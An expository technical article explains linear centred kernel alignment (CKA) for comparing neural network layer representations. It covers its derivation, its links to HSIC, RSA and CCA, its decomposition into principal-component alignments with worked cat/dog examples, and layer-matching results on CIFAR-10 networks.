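# Linear CKA and its decomposition into alignments of principal components

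## What linear CKA compares and how it is computed

Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two layers represent the same set of inputs. The layers can come from the same neural network or from different ones. A neural network passes each input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron takes a numerical value for the input, called its activation. Together, a layer's activations form its representation of the input. Researchers use linear CKA, for example, to test whether two networks of the same design arrive at similar representations when their training starts from different random numbers (seeds), or to find which layers of a deep network barely differ from their neighbours. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced the measure to neural network research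 in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, though its mathematics is much older.

### Comparing examples when the neurons do not match

Two layers may have different numbers of neurons, such as 64 and 512. Even in two networks with the same architecture, the seventeenth neuron of one need not correspond to the seventeenth neuron of the other. But both layers receive the same set of examples, so we can measure how similar each pair of examples is within each layer and compare the two tables of similarities.

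Linear CKA starts with a layer's activation matrix X, which has one row per example and one column per neuron. A second layer gives a matrix Y, with rows for the same n examples in the same order and any number of columns. Both matrices are centred by subtracting each column's mean over the examples, so that every column sums to zero. After centring, the dot product of two rows of X (multiply the activations neuron by neuron and add up) is large and positive when the two examples have similar activations, and negative when their activations lie on opposite sides of the average. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, contains all these dot products. It has n rows and n columns however many neurons the layer has, so layers of different widths can be compared.

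For example, two layers, X and Y, might process the same four pictures: a black cat, a white cat, a black dog and a white dog. Layer X has two neurons, one with activation +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the other with +1 for black animals and −1 for white ones. Its Gram matrix has 2 for each picture with itself, 0 for two pictures that differ only in species or only in colour, and −2 for two that differ in both. Layer Y has a single neuron, with activation +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so its Gram matrix has 1 where both pictures show the same species and −1 elsewhere.

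The singular value decomposition splits a centred X into a sum of parts, each made of a unit-length pattern over the examples (u), a unit-length direction among the neurons (v) and a singular value that sets the part's size. The patterns u are the principal components. The square of each singular value is the corresponding component's eigenvalue λ, which is proportional to the variance that the component explains. The neuron directions cancel out in the Gram matrix, leaving XXᵀ = Σ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, so the score depends only on the two representations' eigenvalues and the dot products between their principal components.

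### The formula

For centred X and Y,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix. The formula appears to compare neurons, since YᵀX holds one dot product for every pairing of a neuron in Y with a neuron in X. Verma, in *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail*, goes line by line through the algebra that turns this into a comparison of examples:

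‖YᵀX‖² = tr(XᵀYYᵀX) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared entries of any matrix M sum to tr(MᵀM), which gives the first expression. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change its trace, which gives the next. Writing out the matrix product and using the symmetry of Gram matrices gives the final sum, which is the dot product of the two Gram matrices treated as long vectors. Setting Y equal to X in the same identity shows that ‖XᵀX‖ = ‖XXᵀ‖, so the denominator is the product of the lengths of those vectors. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices.

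For the four pictures, YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, so the numerator is 16. The Gram matrices also give 16, because the four diagonal entries contribute 2 each, and so do the four entries for pairs that differ in both species and colour. The denominator is √32 × 4, or about 22.6, so the score is 0.71.

The score cannot be negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares, and it cannot exceed 1, because it is a cosine. It is 1 when one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other. If a layer gives every example the same activations, its centred matrix is all zeros and the score is undefined.

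In practice, people rarely build the Gram matrices. Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTAlign* that the neuron form needs memory of order nd + d², where d is the number of neurons in the wider layer. With 50,000 images and two layers of 512 neurons, YᵀX has about 262,000 entries, while a single Gram matrix has 2.5 billion.

### HSIC and the older names of the score

Kornblith and colleagues reached the formula through the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. It starts from two n-by-n tables K and L, in which a chosen function, the kernel, rates the similarity of each pair of examples. The usual estimate is

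HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the matrix that carries out the centring. If the kernel is the plain dot product, K is XXᵀ and L is YYᵀ, and HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between all neurons of X and all neurons of Y. This quantity depends on units: doubling every activation in X quadruples it. Dividing by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L) removes the dependence, and the result is CKA. The division has a statistical price, since HSIC has an unbiased estimator and CKA, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance*, has none.

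Other kernels give other versions of CKA. The most common nonlinear version uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two examples and σ is the bandwidth. A small σ emphasizes close neighbours. Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that this version tends to linear CKA as σ grows, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ².

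Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is equivalent to two older statistics, Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951) and Robert and Escoufier's RV coefficient (1976). In machine learning, it comes from work on choosing a kernel for a classification task. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues defined alignment as the cosine between two Gram matrices, one of which could be built from the correct labels, but they did not centre the matrices. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh added centring in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) and showed how much it matters.

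Their example can be restated in terms of neurons. One neuron matches the labels, with activation −1 for every example of one class and +1 for every example of the other, and a second neuron has activation 1 for every example. The second neuron carries no information about the examples, but it lowers the uncentred alignment with the labels to 0.707 when the classes are of equal size. The centred alignment is 1 whatever the class sizes. Centring can matter far more on real data. Cortes and colleagues correlated the alignment of various kernels with the accuracy those kernels achieved, and on the Splice data set the correlation was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without. Offsets can also inflate a score. If the activations of two unrelated layers all lie far above zero and vary little, their uncentred Gram matrices are both nearly constant, and the cosine between them is close to 1.

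Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, is closely related to linear CKA. It usually starts from a table of distances between the responses to each pair of stimuli, then correlates the tables from two brains, or from a brain and a network. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) showed that one form of RSA is equivalent to linear CKA. The squared distance between examples i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the Gram matrix. Centring the table of squared distances along both rows and columns removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along each row, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant along each column. This leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor −2 occurs in both tables, so it cancels when we take the cosine between them.

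Most RSA studies skip this centring, so their scores differ from linear CKA. Suppose two layers have one neuron each, and three inputs produce activations of 1, −1 and 0 in the first layer and 1, 1 and −2 in the second. The activations are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances between inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and the cosine between these uncentred distance tables is 1/3. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane brings the uncentred score below 1/3. The equivalence holds for squared Euclidean distances compared by cosine, but not for versions of RSA that compare rank orders.

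### Which changes leave the score alone

Rotating the activations, which replaces X with XQ where QQᵀ = I, leaves the Gram matrix unchanged because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Multiplying all activations by a number c multiplies the Gram matrix by c², which the normalisation cancels. A general invertible linear map A changes the Gram matrix to XAAᵀXᵀ, which stretches some patterns over the examples relative to others, and the normalisation does not cancel this.

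Unlike linear CKA, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same result after any invertible linear map of either layer, as the four pictures show. CCA finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly over the examples, then repeatedly finds the next best pair uncorrelated with those already found. A common summary is the mean of the squared correlations. The correlations depend only on the space that the columns of each matrix span, which an invertible linear map leaves unchanged.

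| Change to layer X | Linear CKA with Y | Mean squared CCA with Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 1 |
| Any rotation, or every activation × 10 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Colour neuron × 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Species neuron × 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Replacing the colour neuron by 100 copies of itself has the same effect on CKA as multiplying it by 10.

Replacing X with XA, for any invertible matrix A, does not change the similarity that CCA measures. There is a good case for this invariance, because the next layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and multiplying those weights by A⁻¹ gives the same output as before. Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons why a similarity measure should still be sensitive to the change, and these are the reasons for choosing linear CKA over CCA.

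One argument against invariance to invertible linear maps is a theorem. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n examples, p neurons and rank n, which requires at least as many neurons as examples. If a similarity measure s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any Z. To prove it, add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same for Y. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z). Centring lowers the rank to at most n − 1, but the result still holds for two centred matrices of that rank, because the columns of each span the space of all vectors whose entries sum to zero. Setting Z = Y shows that X gets the same score against Y as Y gets against itself, whatever the two layers have learned. This matters in practice for convolutional image networks, where a layer can have more neurons than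 the training set has images.

The theorem does not apply when examples clearly outnumber neurons. The other answer, that the scale of different directions in a layer carries information, does not depend on the sample. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts weights in small steps. In linear models, it converges first along the input directions with the largest variance, so stretching a layer changes what the next layer learns even if it does not change what the next layer could compute. Rotating a layer does not have this effect in linear models. Kornblith and colleagues also took two networks trained from different seeds and plotted the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, on the first two principal components of a middle layer in each. The two plots looked alike. A measure invariant to all invertible maps gives the same score to networks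 that match only in their large components as to networks that match only in their small ones.

A measure that is invariant to both rotation and the scale of each neuron is invariant to all invertible maps, so the theorem applies to it. This is because every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate stretch of each axis, followed by another rotation (in each case possibly with a reflection). Orthogonal Procrustes distance, another alternative, is like CKA in being invariant to rotation but not to all invertible maps. It is the mismatch ‖Y − XQ‖ that remains after the best possible rotation Q, and its square equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of these singular values, which gives the largest of them more influence.

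The value of this sensitivity to scale is disputed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA is not guaranteed to be near 1 even when two networks compute exactly the same function from one layer to the next and share the same reduced core of features, because unequal scaling and duplicate features can lower the score. Removing those differences first restores the guarantee. The disagreement seems to us to be more about which question is being asked than about the mathematics. CCA suits studies of what a later layer could read out with a linear map, and linear CKA suits studies of the geometry that training produced, including how much of the variance each pattern accounts for.

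## The decomposition into principal components, worked by hand

Linear CKA gives more influence to patterns that carry more variance, and an exact formula shows how much more. Kornblith and colleagues used it to explain how the score differs from CCA. If λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and principal components of X, and μⱼ and vⱼ are those of Y, then

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²)

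where ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the dot product of the two components. Each term in the numerator is a squared cosine, which measures how closely one component of X matches one component of Y, multiplied by the eigenvalues of both. The formula involves no approximation and holds for any two centred activation matrices for which the score exists.

### Derivation

The singular value decompositions of the two matrices are

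X = Σᵢ √λᵢ uᵢpᵢᵀ and Y = Σⱼ √μⱼ vⱼqⱼᵀ

Here pᵢ and qⱼ are unit-length directions among the neurons of X and Y. (The letter v now stands for a component of Y.) Any two different u's have a dot product of 0, and each u has a dot product of 1 with itself. The same holds among the v's, among the p's and among the q's. Multiplying X by its transpose gives

XXᵀ = Σᵢₖ √λᵢ√λₖ uᵢ(pᵢᵀpₖ)uₖᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ

because pᵢᵀpₖ is 0 unless i = k. In the same way, YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ. The numerator of linear CKA is the dot product of these two Gram matrices, which equals the trace of their product:

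tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ tr(uᵢuᵢᵀvⱼvⱼᵀ) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀvⱼ)(vⱼᵀuᵢ) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

The second step moves the first factor, uᵢ, to the end of the product, which leaves two ordinary numbers multiplied together. For the denominator, put X in the place of Y:

‖XXᵀ‖² = Σᵢₖ λᵢλₖ⟨uᵢ, uₖ⟩² = Σᵢ λᵢ²

The last sum has only one index because different components of the same matrix have a dot product of 0. The length of YYᵀ is √Σⱼμⱼ² for the same reason, and dividing the numerator by the two lengths gives the formula.

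The u's and v's are patterns over examples, with one number for each input. Many textbooks instead use "principal component" for the directions p and q, so the formula is easy to misread. The dot product of p and q is undefined if the layers have different widths, and it means little if they have the same width, because the neurons do not correspond. The dot product of u and v always makes sense because both layers received the same examples in the same order. Every component with a non-zero eigenvalue is a weighted sum of centred columns, so its values sum to zero. The dot product of two such components, each of unit length, is therefore their correlation over the examples. Squaring it removes the sign, which the singular value decomposition leaves arbitrary.

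The sum runs over every pair (i, j), not only the pairs with i = j, so a strong component of X can contribute through its overlap with the fifth component of Y.

### An example with four pictures

We can work through the full calculation with the four pictures of cats and dogs. Let the components of X be species (u₁) and colour (u₂), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. Let Y have eigenvalues 8 and 2, and let its components be those of X rotated by 60 degrees, so that v₁ = 0.5u₁ + 0.87u₂ and v₂ = −0.87u₁ + 0.5u₂.

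| Picture | u₁ | u₂ | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| White cat | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.18 | −0.68 |
| Black dog | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| White dog | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.68 | 0.18 |

The dot product of u₁ and v₁ is 0.5, so their squared cosine is 0.25. The two components of Y span the same plane as those of X, so the squared cosines of u₁ with v₁ and v₂ add up to 1, and the one with v₂ is 0.75. For u₂, the squared cosine is 0.75 with v₁ and 0.25 with v₂.

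| Pair | λᵢμⱼ | Squared cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ and v₁ | 72 | 0.25 | 18 |
| u₁ and v₂ | 18 | 0.75 | 13.5 |
| u₂ and v₁ | 8 | 0.75 | 6 |
| u₂ and v₂ | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The products add up to 38. The denominator is √(81 + 1) × √(64 + 4), or 74.67, so CKA is 38/74.67, about 0.51. More than half of the numerator comes from the two pairs whose components have different positions in their spectra. Without those pairs, the result would be 0.25.

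We can check this against the definition of CKA as the cosine between the Gram matrices, which doesn't use the squared cosines. Each entry of XXᵀ is 9 times the product of two pictures' values in u₁, plus the product of their values in u₂. For the black cat and the white cat, this is 9 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 2. We compute the entries of YYᵀ the same way from v₁ and v₂, with weights 8 and 2 instead of 9 and 1.

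| Entries of the Gram matrices | Number | XXᵀ | YYᵀ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat with itself, white dog with itself | 2 | 2.5 | 3.80 | 19 |
| White cat with itself, black dog with itself | 2 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 6 |
| Same species, different colour | 4 | 2 | −0.75 | −6 |
| Same colour, different species | 4 | −2 | 0.75 | −6 |
| Black cat with white dog | 2 | −2.5 | −3.80 | 19 |
| White cat with black dog | 2 | −2.5 | −1.20 | 6 |

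The contributions again add up to 38, and the squared entries of the two matrices add up to 82 and 68, as they should.

Rotating the components of Y by a different angle changes the CKA score. If C is the squared cosine of the angle between u₁ and v₁, the numerator is 74C + 26(1 − C), so CKA rises linearly from 0.35 at C = 0 to 0.99 at C = 1. CCA is 1 at every angle because the two layers always span the same plane.

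### What the weights add up to

It helps to give each eigenvalue its share of the denominator. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write the score in this form. With

aᵢ = λᵢ/√Σλ², bⱼ = μⱼ/√Σμ² and cᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

the formula becomes CKA = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼcᵢⱼ, and aᵢbⱼ is the weight on the pair (i, j). In the example the four weights are 0.96, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.03. They add up to 1.34, so CKA is a weighted sum of squared cosines but not a weighted average.

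The a's add up to Σλ/√Σλ², which is the square root of the participation ratio of X, (Σλ)²/Σλ². The b's add up to the square root of the participation ratio of Y. The weights sum to the product of these two square roots, which is the geometric mean of the participation ratios (1.22 and 1.47 in the example).

The participation ratio is an effective number of dimensions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are 0, the ratio is n. If one of those n eigenvalues then shrinks, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n. If two layers have ten equal eigenvalues each, and the rest are 0, the weights on their 100 pairs of components sum to 10.

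We have not found the sum of the weights stated in this form, but it follows from quantities that *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) discusses. One is the effective number of shared dimensions, which Giaffar and colleagues introduced earlier. Dividing its formula by the formula for linear CKA gives the geometric mean of the participation ratios. In the example, the effective number of shared dimensions is 0.51 × 1.34, or 0.68.

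To turn the score into a true average, we would divide it by the total weight. Each pair's weight would then be the product of the two components' shares of the variance. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) also describes the score this way in words, although the formula beside the description has the usual denominator. The difference matters because, with the averaged version, a layer compared with itself would score 1 divided by its participation ratio, a quantity that Harvey and colleagues also derive. A layer with ten equal components would score 0.1 against itself.

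The eigenvalues also have a meaning for what a later layer or a probe can easily read out. Harvey and colleagues consider a linear readout Xw that should follow a target z, a list with one number per example. The weights w maximise the dot product of the readout with the target, minus a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The best readout is proportional to

XXᵀz = Σᵢ λᵢ⟨uᵢ, z⟩uᵢ

The best readout from X contains the target's component along uᵢ, multiplied by λᵢ, because a pattern with large variance needs only small weights. Harvey and colleagues then compute the best readout from Y for the same target, take the dot product of the two readouts, and average over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. After normalisation, the result is exactly linear CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the readout instead of the weights, the λ's cancel, and for two layers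 of the same width the result is the mean squared CCA correlation.

### Why the score cannot exceed 1

A total weight above 1 might seem to allow a score above 1. It does not, because the squared cosines cannot all be large at once. For a fixed i, the sum of cᵢⱼ over j is the squared length of the projection of uᵢ onto the space that the v's span. Since uᵢ has length 1, this sum is at most 1. By the same reasoning, the sum over i for a fixed j is at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the lengths of the two lists multiplied, then gives

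Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼcᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ√cᵢⱼ)(bⱼ√cᵢⱼ) ≤ √(Σᵢⱼ aᵢ²cᵢⱼ) √(Σᵢⱼ bⱼ²cᵢⱼ) ≤ √Σᵢaᵢ² √Σⱼbⱼ² = 1

The final equality holds because the squares of the a's (not the a's themselves) sum to 1, as do the squares of the b's.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which applies linear CKA to weight matrices, proves the same limit directly from the Gram matrices and shows that CKA reaches it only when those matrices are proportional. This means that the two layers' principal components must have the same patterns and the same relative eigenvalues.

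For two given spectra the ceiling is usually lower than 1. Kornblith and colleagues apply von Neumann's trace inequality to a regularised form of CCA in an appendix, and applied to linear CKA it gives

CKA ≤ Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

with both spectra in descending order. This is the cosine between the two lists of eigenvalues, and CKA attains it when each component of X coincides with the component of Y at the same position. In the example it is 74/74.67, or 0.99. It can be far lower. If X has one component and Y has ten equal ones, the ceiling is 1/√10, or 0.32, however the components line up. A modest score can therefore come from different spectra alone, and it is worth computing the ceiling before blaming the components.

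### When the two first components decide the score

In networks where the first component explains most of the variance, the double sum effectively has one term. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) state in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* that as the fraction of variance explained by the first components approaches 1, CKA approaches ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², the squared cosine of the two first components. They used this to explain long runs of similar layers in large image networks. Their 2022 paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, repeats the statement and makes explicit that the condition applies to both representations.

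Neither paper says how close the score is to its limit when the first components do not explain all the variance, so we derived the following error bound ourselves. We write C for ⟨u₁, v₁⟩² and split the sum Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼcᵢⱼ into four parts.

- The pair of first components contributes a₁b₁C.
- The first component of X with the later components of Y contributes a₁ times the sum of bⱼc₁ⱼ over j ≥ 2. The squared cosines in this sum add up to at most 1 − C, because u₁ has already used up C of its unit length, and no bⱼ in it exceeds b₂. The contribution is at most a₁b₂(1 − C).
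- The later components of X with the first component of Y contribute at most b₁a₂(1 − C), by the same argument.
- The later components of X with the later components of Y contribute at most √(1 − a₁²)√(1 − b₁²). This is the Cauchy–Schwarz argument again, applied to what remains of each spectrum.

None of the four parts can be negative, so

0 ≤ CKA − a₁b₁C ≤ (1 − C)(a₁b₂ + b₁a₂) + √((1 − a₁²)(1 − b₁²))

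If we know only the two leading weights, we can replace a₂ by √(1 − a₁²) and b₂ by √(1 − b₁²), which are at least as large. This gives the simpler bound

0 ≤ CKA − a₁b₁C ≤ (1 − C)(a₁√(1 − b₁²) + b₁√(1 − a₁²)) + √((1 − a₁²)(1 − b₁²))

As a₁ and b₁ both approach 1, the right-hand side goes to 0 and a₁b₁C goes to C, which proves the limit.

In the four-picture example, the first components explain 90% and 80% of the variance, and C is 0.25. The bound places CKA between 0.24 and 0.53, and the true value of 0.51 is twice C. So even 90% and 80% are not enough to read the score as the match between the first components. Now keep the angle of 60 degrees and give both layers the eigenvalues 99 and 1. The numerator is

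99² × 0.25 + 2 × 99 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 2599

and the denominator is 99² + 1 = 9802. CKA is about 0.265, close to the limit of 0.25. The bound allows values from 0.250 to 0.265, so in this case it is almost exact.

### Dominance in squared eigenvalues

The bound depends on the first component's share of the squared eigenvalues, a₁² = λ₁²/Σλ², and not directly on its share of the variance, λ₁/Σλ. If the first component explains nearly all of the variance, a₁² is also close to 1, so the condition that Nguyen and colleagues state is sufficient, but it is not necessary. Suppose the first component explains 20% of the variance and 800 other components explain 0.1% each. The squared shares are 0.04 for the first component and 800 × 0.000001 = 0.0008 for the others combined, so a₁² is 0.04/0.0408, or about 0.98.

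| Variance in first component | Rest of the variance | a₁² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 component | 0.99 |
| 20% | 4 equal components | 0.20 |
| 20% | 800 equal components | 0.98 |
| 5% | 800 equal components | 0.69 |

If the first component in both layers explains 20% of the variance, 800 small components share the rest, and C is still 0.25, the first form of the bound puts CKA between 0.245 and 0.272. CKA is much closer to C here than in the four-picture example, even though the first components there explained 90% and 80% of the variance. The spread of the remaining variance also matters. If both layers have eigenvalues of 9 and 1, a₁² is slightly higher, at 0.99, but CKA is 0.41, because the remaining variance is all in one component, which can overlap strongly with the other layer's first component. When 800 components share the remaining variance, each has so little weight that its overlap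 with the other layer's first component adds little to CKA.

All pairs other than the pair of first components can together contribute at most 0.03 to the score, however the components line up, even though the spectrum's participation ratio of 24.5 might suggest that some two dozen dimensions influence it. The total weight is also 24.5, and the pair of first components accounts for only 0.98 of it. But the rest is spread over more than 600,000 pairs, and the squared cosines of any one component with all those of the other layer add up to at most 1.

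Changing the layer shows the same thing. Suppose we copy the layer and replace the patterns of all 800 small components, keeping the eigenvalues and the first component. This changes 80% of the variance, yet the CKA between the original and the copy is still at least 0.98. If we instead replace only the first component's pattern with one uncorrelated with everything in the original, CKA drops to 0.02, even though only 20% of the variance has changed.

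Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the general rule in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. Replacing the k-th component with noise of the same variance lowers CKA with the original to approximately 1 − λₖ²/Σλ². They compared this with the normalised Bures similarity, which is closely related to Procrustes distance and falls only to about 1 − λₖ/Σλ. For the first component in our example, CKA falls to 0.02 and the normalised Bures similarity to 0.8. They differ because CKA squares the singular values of XᵀY, whereas the normalised Bures similarity, like Procrustes distance, does not.

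The weighting can change the conclusion of a real comparison, as an experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues shows. They took the image representations of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts, and transformed them linearly to agree better with human judgments of similarity. They optimized one transform, which they call naive, only for this agreement, and another, gLocal, also to keep similar images close together. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the gLocal representation had a higher CKA with the naive one than with the original. The result was much the same when they kept only the ten largest components, but when they kept only the other 758, gLocal was closer to the original.

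The small components carried signal. The gLocal transform preserved the nearest neighbour of 76% of the images, compared with 12% for the naive transform. The full score alone would not have shown how much of the original's fine structure gLocal retained. We think computing the score both with and without the leading components is a precaution that takes little extra work whenever a₁ is large.

### One dominant component, or none

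If X has a dominant first component and Y does not, the score does not reduce to C. We can see what it becomes by setting a₁ to 1 and the other a's to 0:

CKA ≈ Σⱼ bⱼ⟨u₁, vⱼ⟩² = u₁ᵀYYᵀu₁/‖YYᵀ‖

This is the overlap of u₁ with the whole spectrum of Y, with each component of Y weighted in proportion to its eigenvalue. It cannot exceed b₁, because the squared cosines add up to at most 1 and b₁ is the largest weight. For a₁ below 1, the first row of the double sum is a₁ times this overlap, and the remaining rows add between 0 and √(1 − a₁²). These statements are again our own. Kornblith and colleagues suggest a related check, which is to multiply each component uᵢ of X by YYᵀ and record how much this stretches and turns it. This shows separately for each component what is summed in the single score.

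The decomposition applies exactly to the earlier comparison of two layers on the four pictures. One layer had a neuron for species and a neuron for colour, and the other had a neuron for species alone. The two-neuron layer has two equal eigenvalues, so each of its components has a weight of 1/√2. The other layer's species neuron matches one of these components perfectly and the other not at all, so CKA is 1/√2, or 0.71. Multiplying the colour neuron by 10 multiplies its eigenvalue by 100, which reduces both the weight of species and the CKA score to 0.01. The same calculation applies when Y is a column of labels for two classes. If one of a layer's ten equally strong components separates the classes perfectly, the layer scores 0.32 against the labels, although a linear probe would make no mistakes on those examples.

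When both spectra are flat, the formula turns into CCA. Let X have p₁ equal eigenvalues and Y have p₂, with p₁ no larger than p₂. Every weight is then 1/√(p₁p₂), while the mean squared CCA correlation is the sum of all the squared cosines divided by p₁. Hence

CKA = (mean squared CCA) × √(p₁/p₂)

This relation is due to Kornblith and colleagues. The two measures agree when X and Y have the same number of components. If X has 10 components and all of them lie in the space spanned by the 40 components of Y, CCA gives 1 and CKA gives 0.5.

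If only Y is flat, the natural comparison is with linear regression. Let R² be the fraction of the total variance of X that a linear regression on Y explains. In terms of components, it is the sum of λᵢcᵢⱼ over all pairs, divided by Σλ. It follows that

CKA = R² × √(participation ratio of X / p₂)

Kornblith and colleagues give an equivalent equation, apparently with a slip, since theirs has √p₁ where the algebra requires √p₂. The equation implies that a flat spectrum with many components lowers the score even if Y contains everything in X. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes such a case. Adding strong random noise to one of two otherwise identical representations makes its spectrum almost flat over all P examples, and CKA falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions of the representation without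 noise. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 0.1.

The weights can vary continuously between the equal weights of CCA and those of linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues show that adding a penalty κ to CCA replaces each eigenvalue λ in the weights with λ/(λ + κ). With κ = 0, every component has the same weight, as in CCA. With κ = 1, eigenvalues of 9 and 1 become 0.9 and 0.5, so the larger component counts 1.8 times as much as the smaller one, compared with 9 times in linear CKA. As κ grows, this ratio approaches 9 and the normalised score tends to linear CKA. They advise against using the intermediate versions for exploration, because the user would have to choose κ and the score would be harder to interpret.

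If λ₁ = λ₂, the singular value decomposition does not determine u₁ and u₂ uniquely, but CKA is unaffected. Any two perpendicular unit-length patterns in the plane of u₁ and u₂ are valid components. In the two-neuron layer, one valid choice is species and colour. Another is the contrast between the black cat and the white dog, together with the contrast between the black dog and the white cat. Against a layer with a single species neuron, the squared cosines are 1 and 0 for the first choice and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. Both pairs sum to 1, and the two components have equal weights, so CKA is 0.71 either way. In general, tied components enter the Gram matrix as λ(u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ), which is the same matrix for every valid choice.

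When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, leaving out a few examples can rotate their components by a large angle while hardly changing the score, so a squared cosine between individual components is unreliable. The first-component limit avoids this problem because a₁² cannot exceed one half if the first two eigenvalues are equal.

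## Matching the layers of separately trained image networks

Linear CKA owes much of its popularity to a sanity check for similarity measures that Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random seeds, each layer of one should resemble the corresponding layer of the other more than it resembles any other layer of that network. On small image networks, linear CKA passed this check, while the CCA-based measures then in use failed.

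They trained ten convolutional networks, each with ten layers, on CIFAR-10. For each layer of one network, they computed the similarity with every layer of another, took the most similar layer as the match, and counted how often the match was at the same depth. They left out the final layer, which outputs the class scores, so guessing among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time.

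Two of the measures were variants of CCA. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps enough of the largest principal components to explain 99% of the variance and applies CCA to them. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of one layer's activations.

| Measure | Weighting | Layers matched |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | Equal | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | Equal | 10.6% |
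| PWCCA | By one layer's activations | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | Equal, without the smallest components | 15.1% |
| HSIC, linear kernel | By both layers' eigenvalues, not normalised | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | By one layer's eigenvalues | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | By both layers' eigenvalues, normalised | 99.3% |

CKA with an RBF kernel did equally well (99.3%) when the bandwidth was 0.8 times the median distance between examples. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, which gives close neighbours the most weight, its accuracy fell to 80.6%.

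### Why the variance weights help

Mean squared CCA doesn't use eigenvalues as weights, linear regression uses those of one layer, and linear CKA uses those of both. Accuracy rises in the same order, from 10.6% to 45.4% to 99.3%. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' explanation that networks trained from different seeds agree on their large components but not on their small ones.

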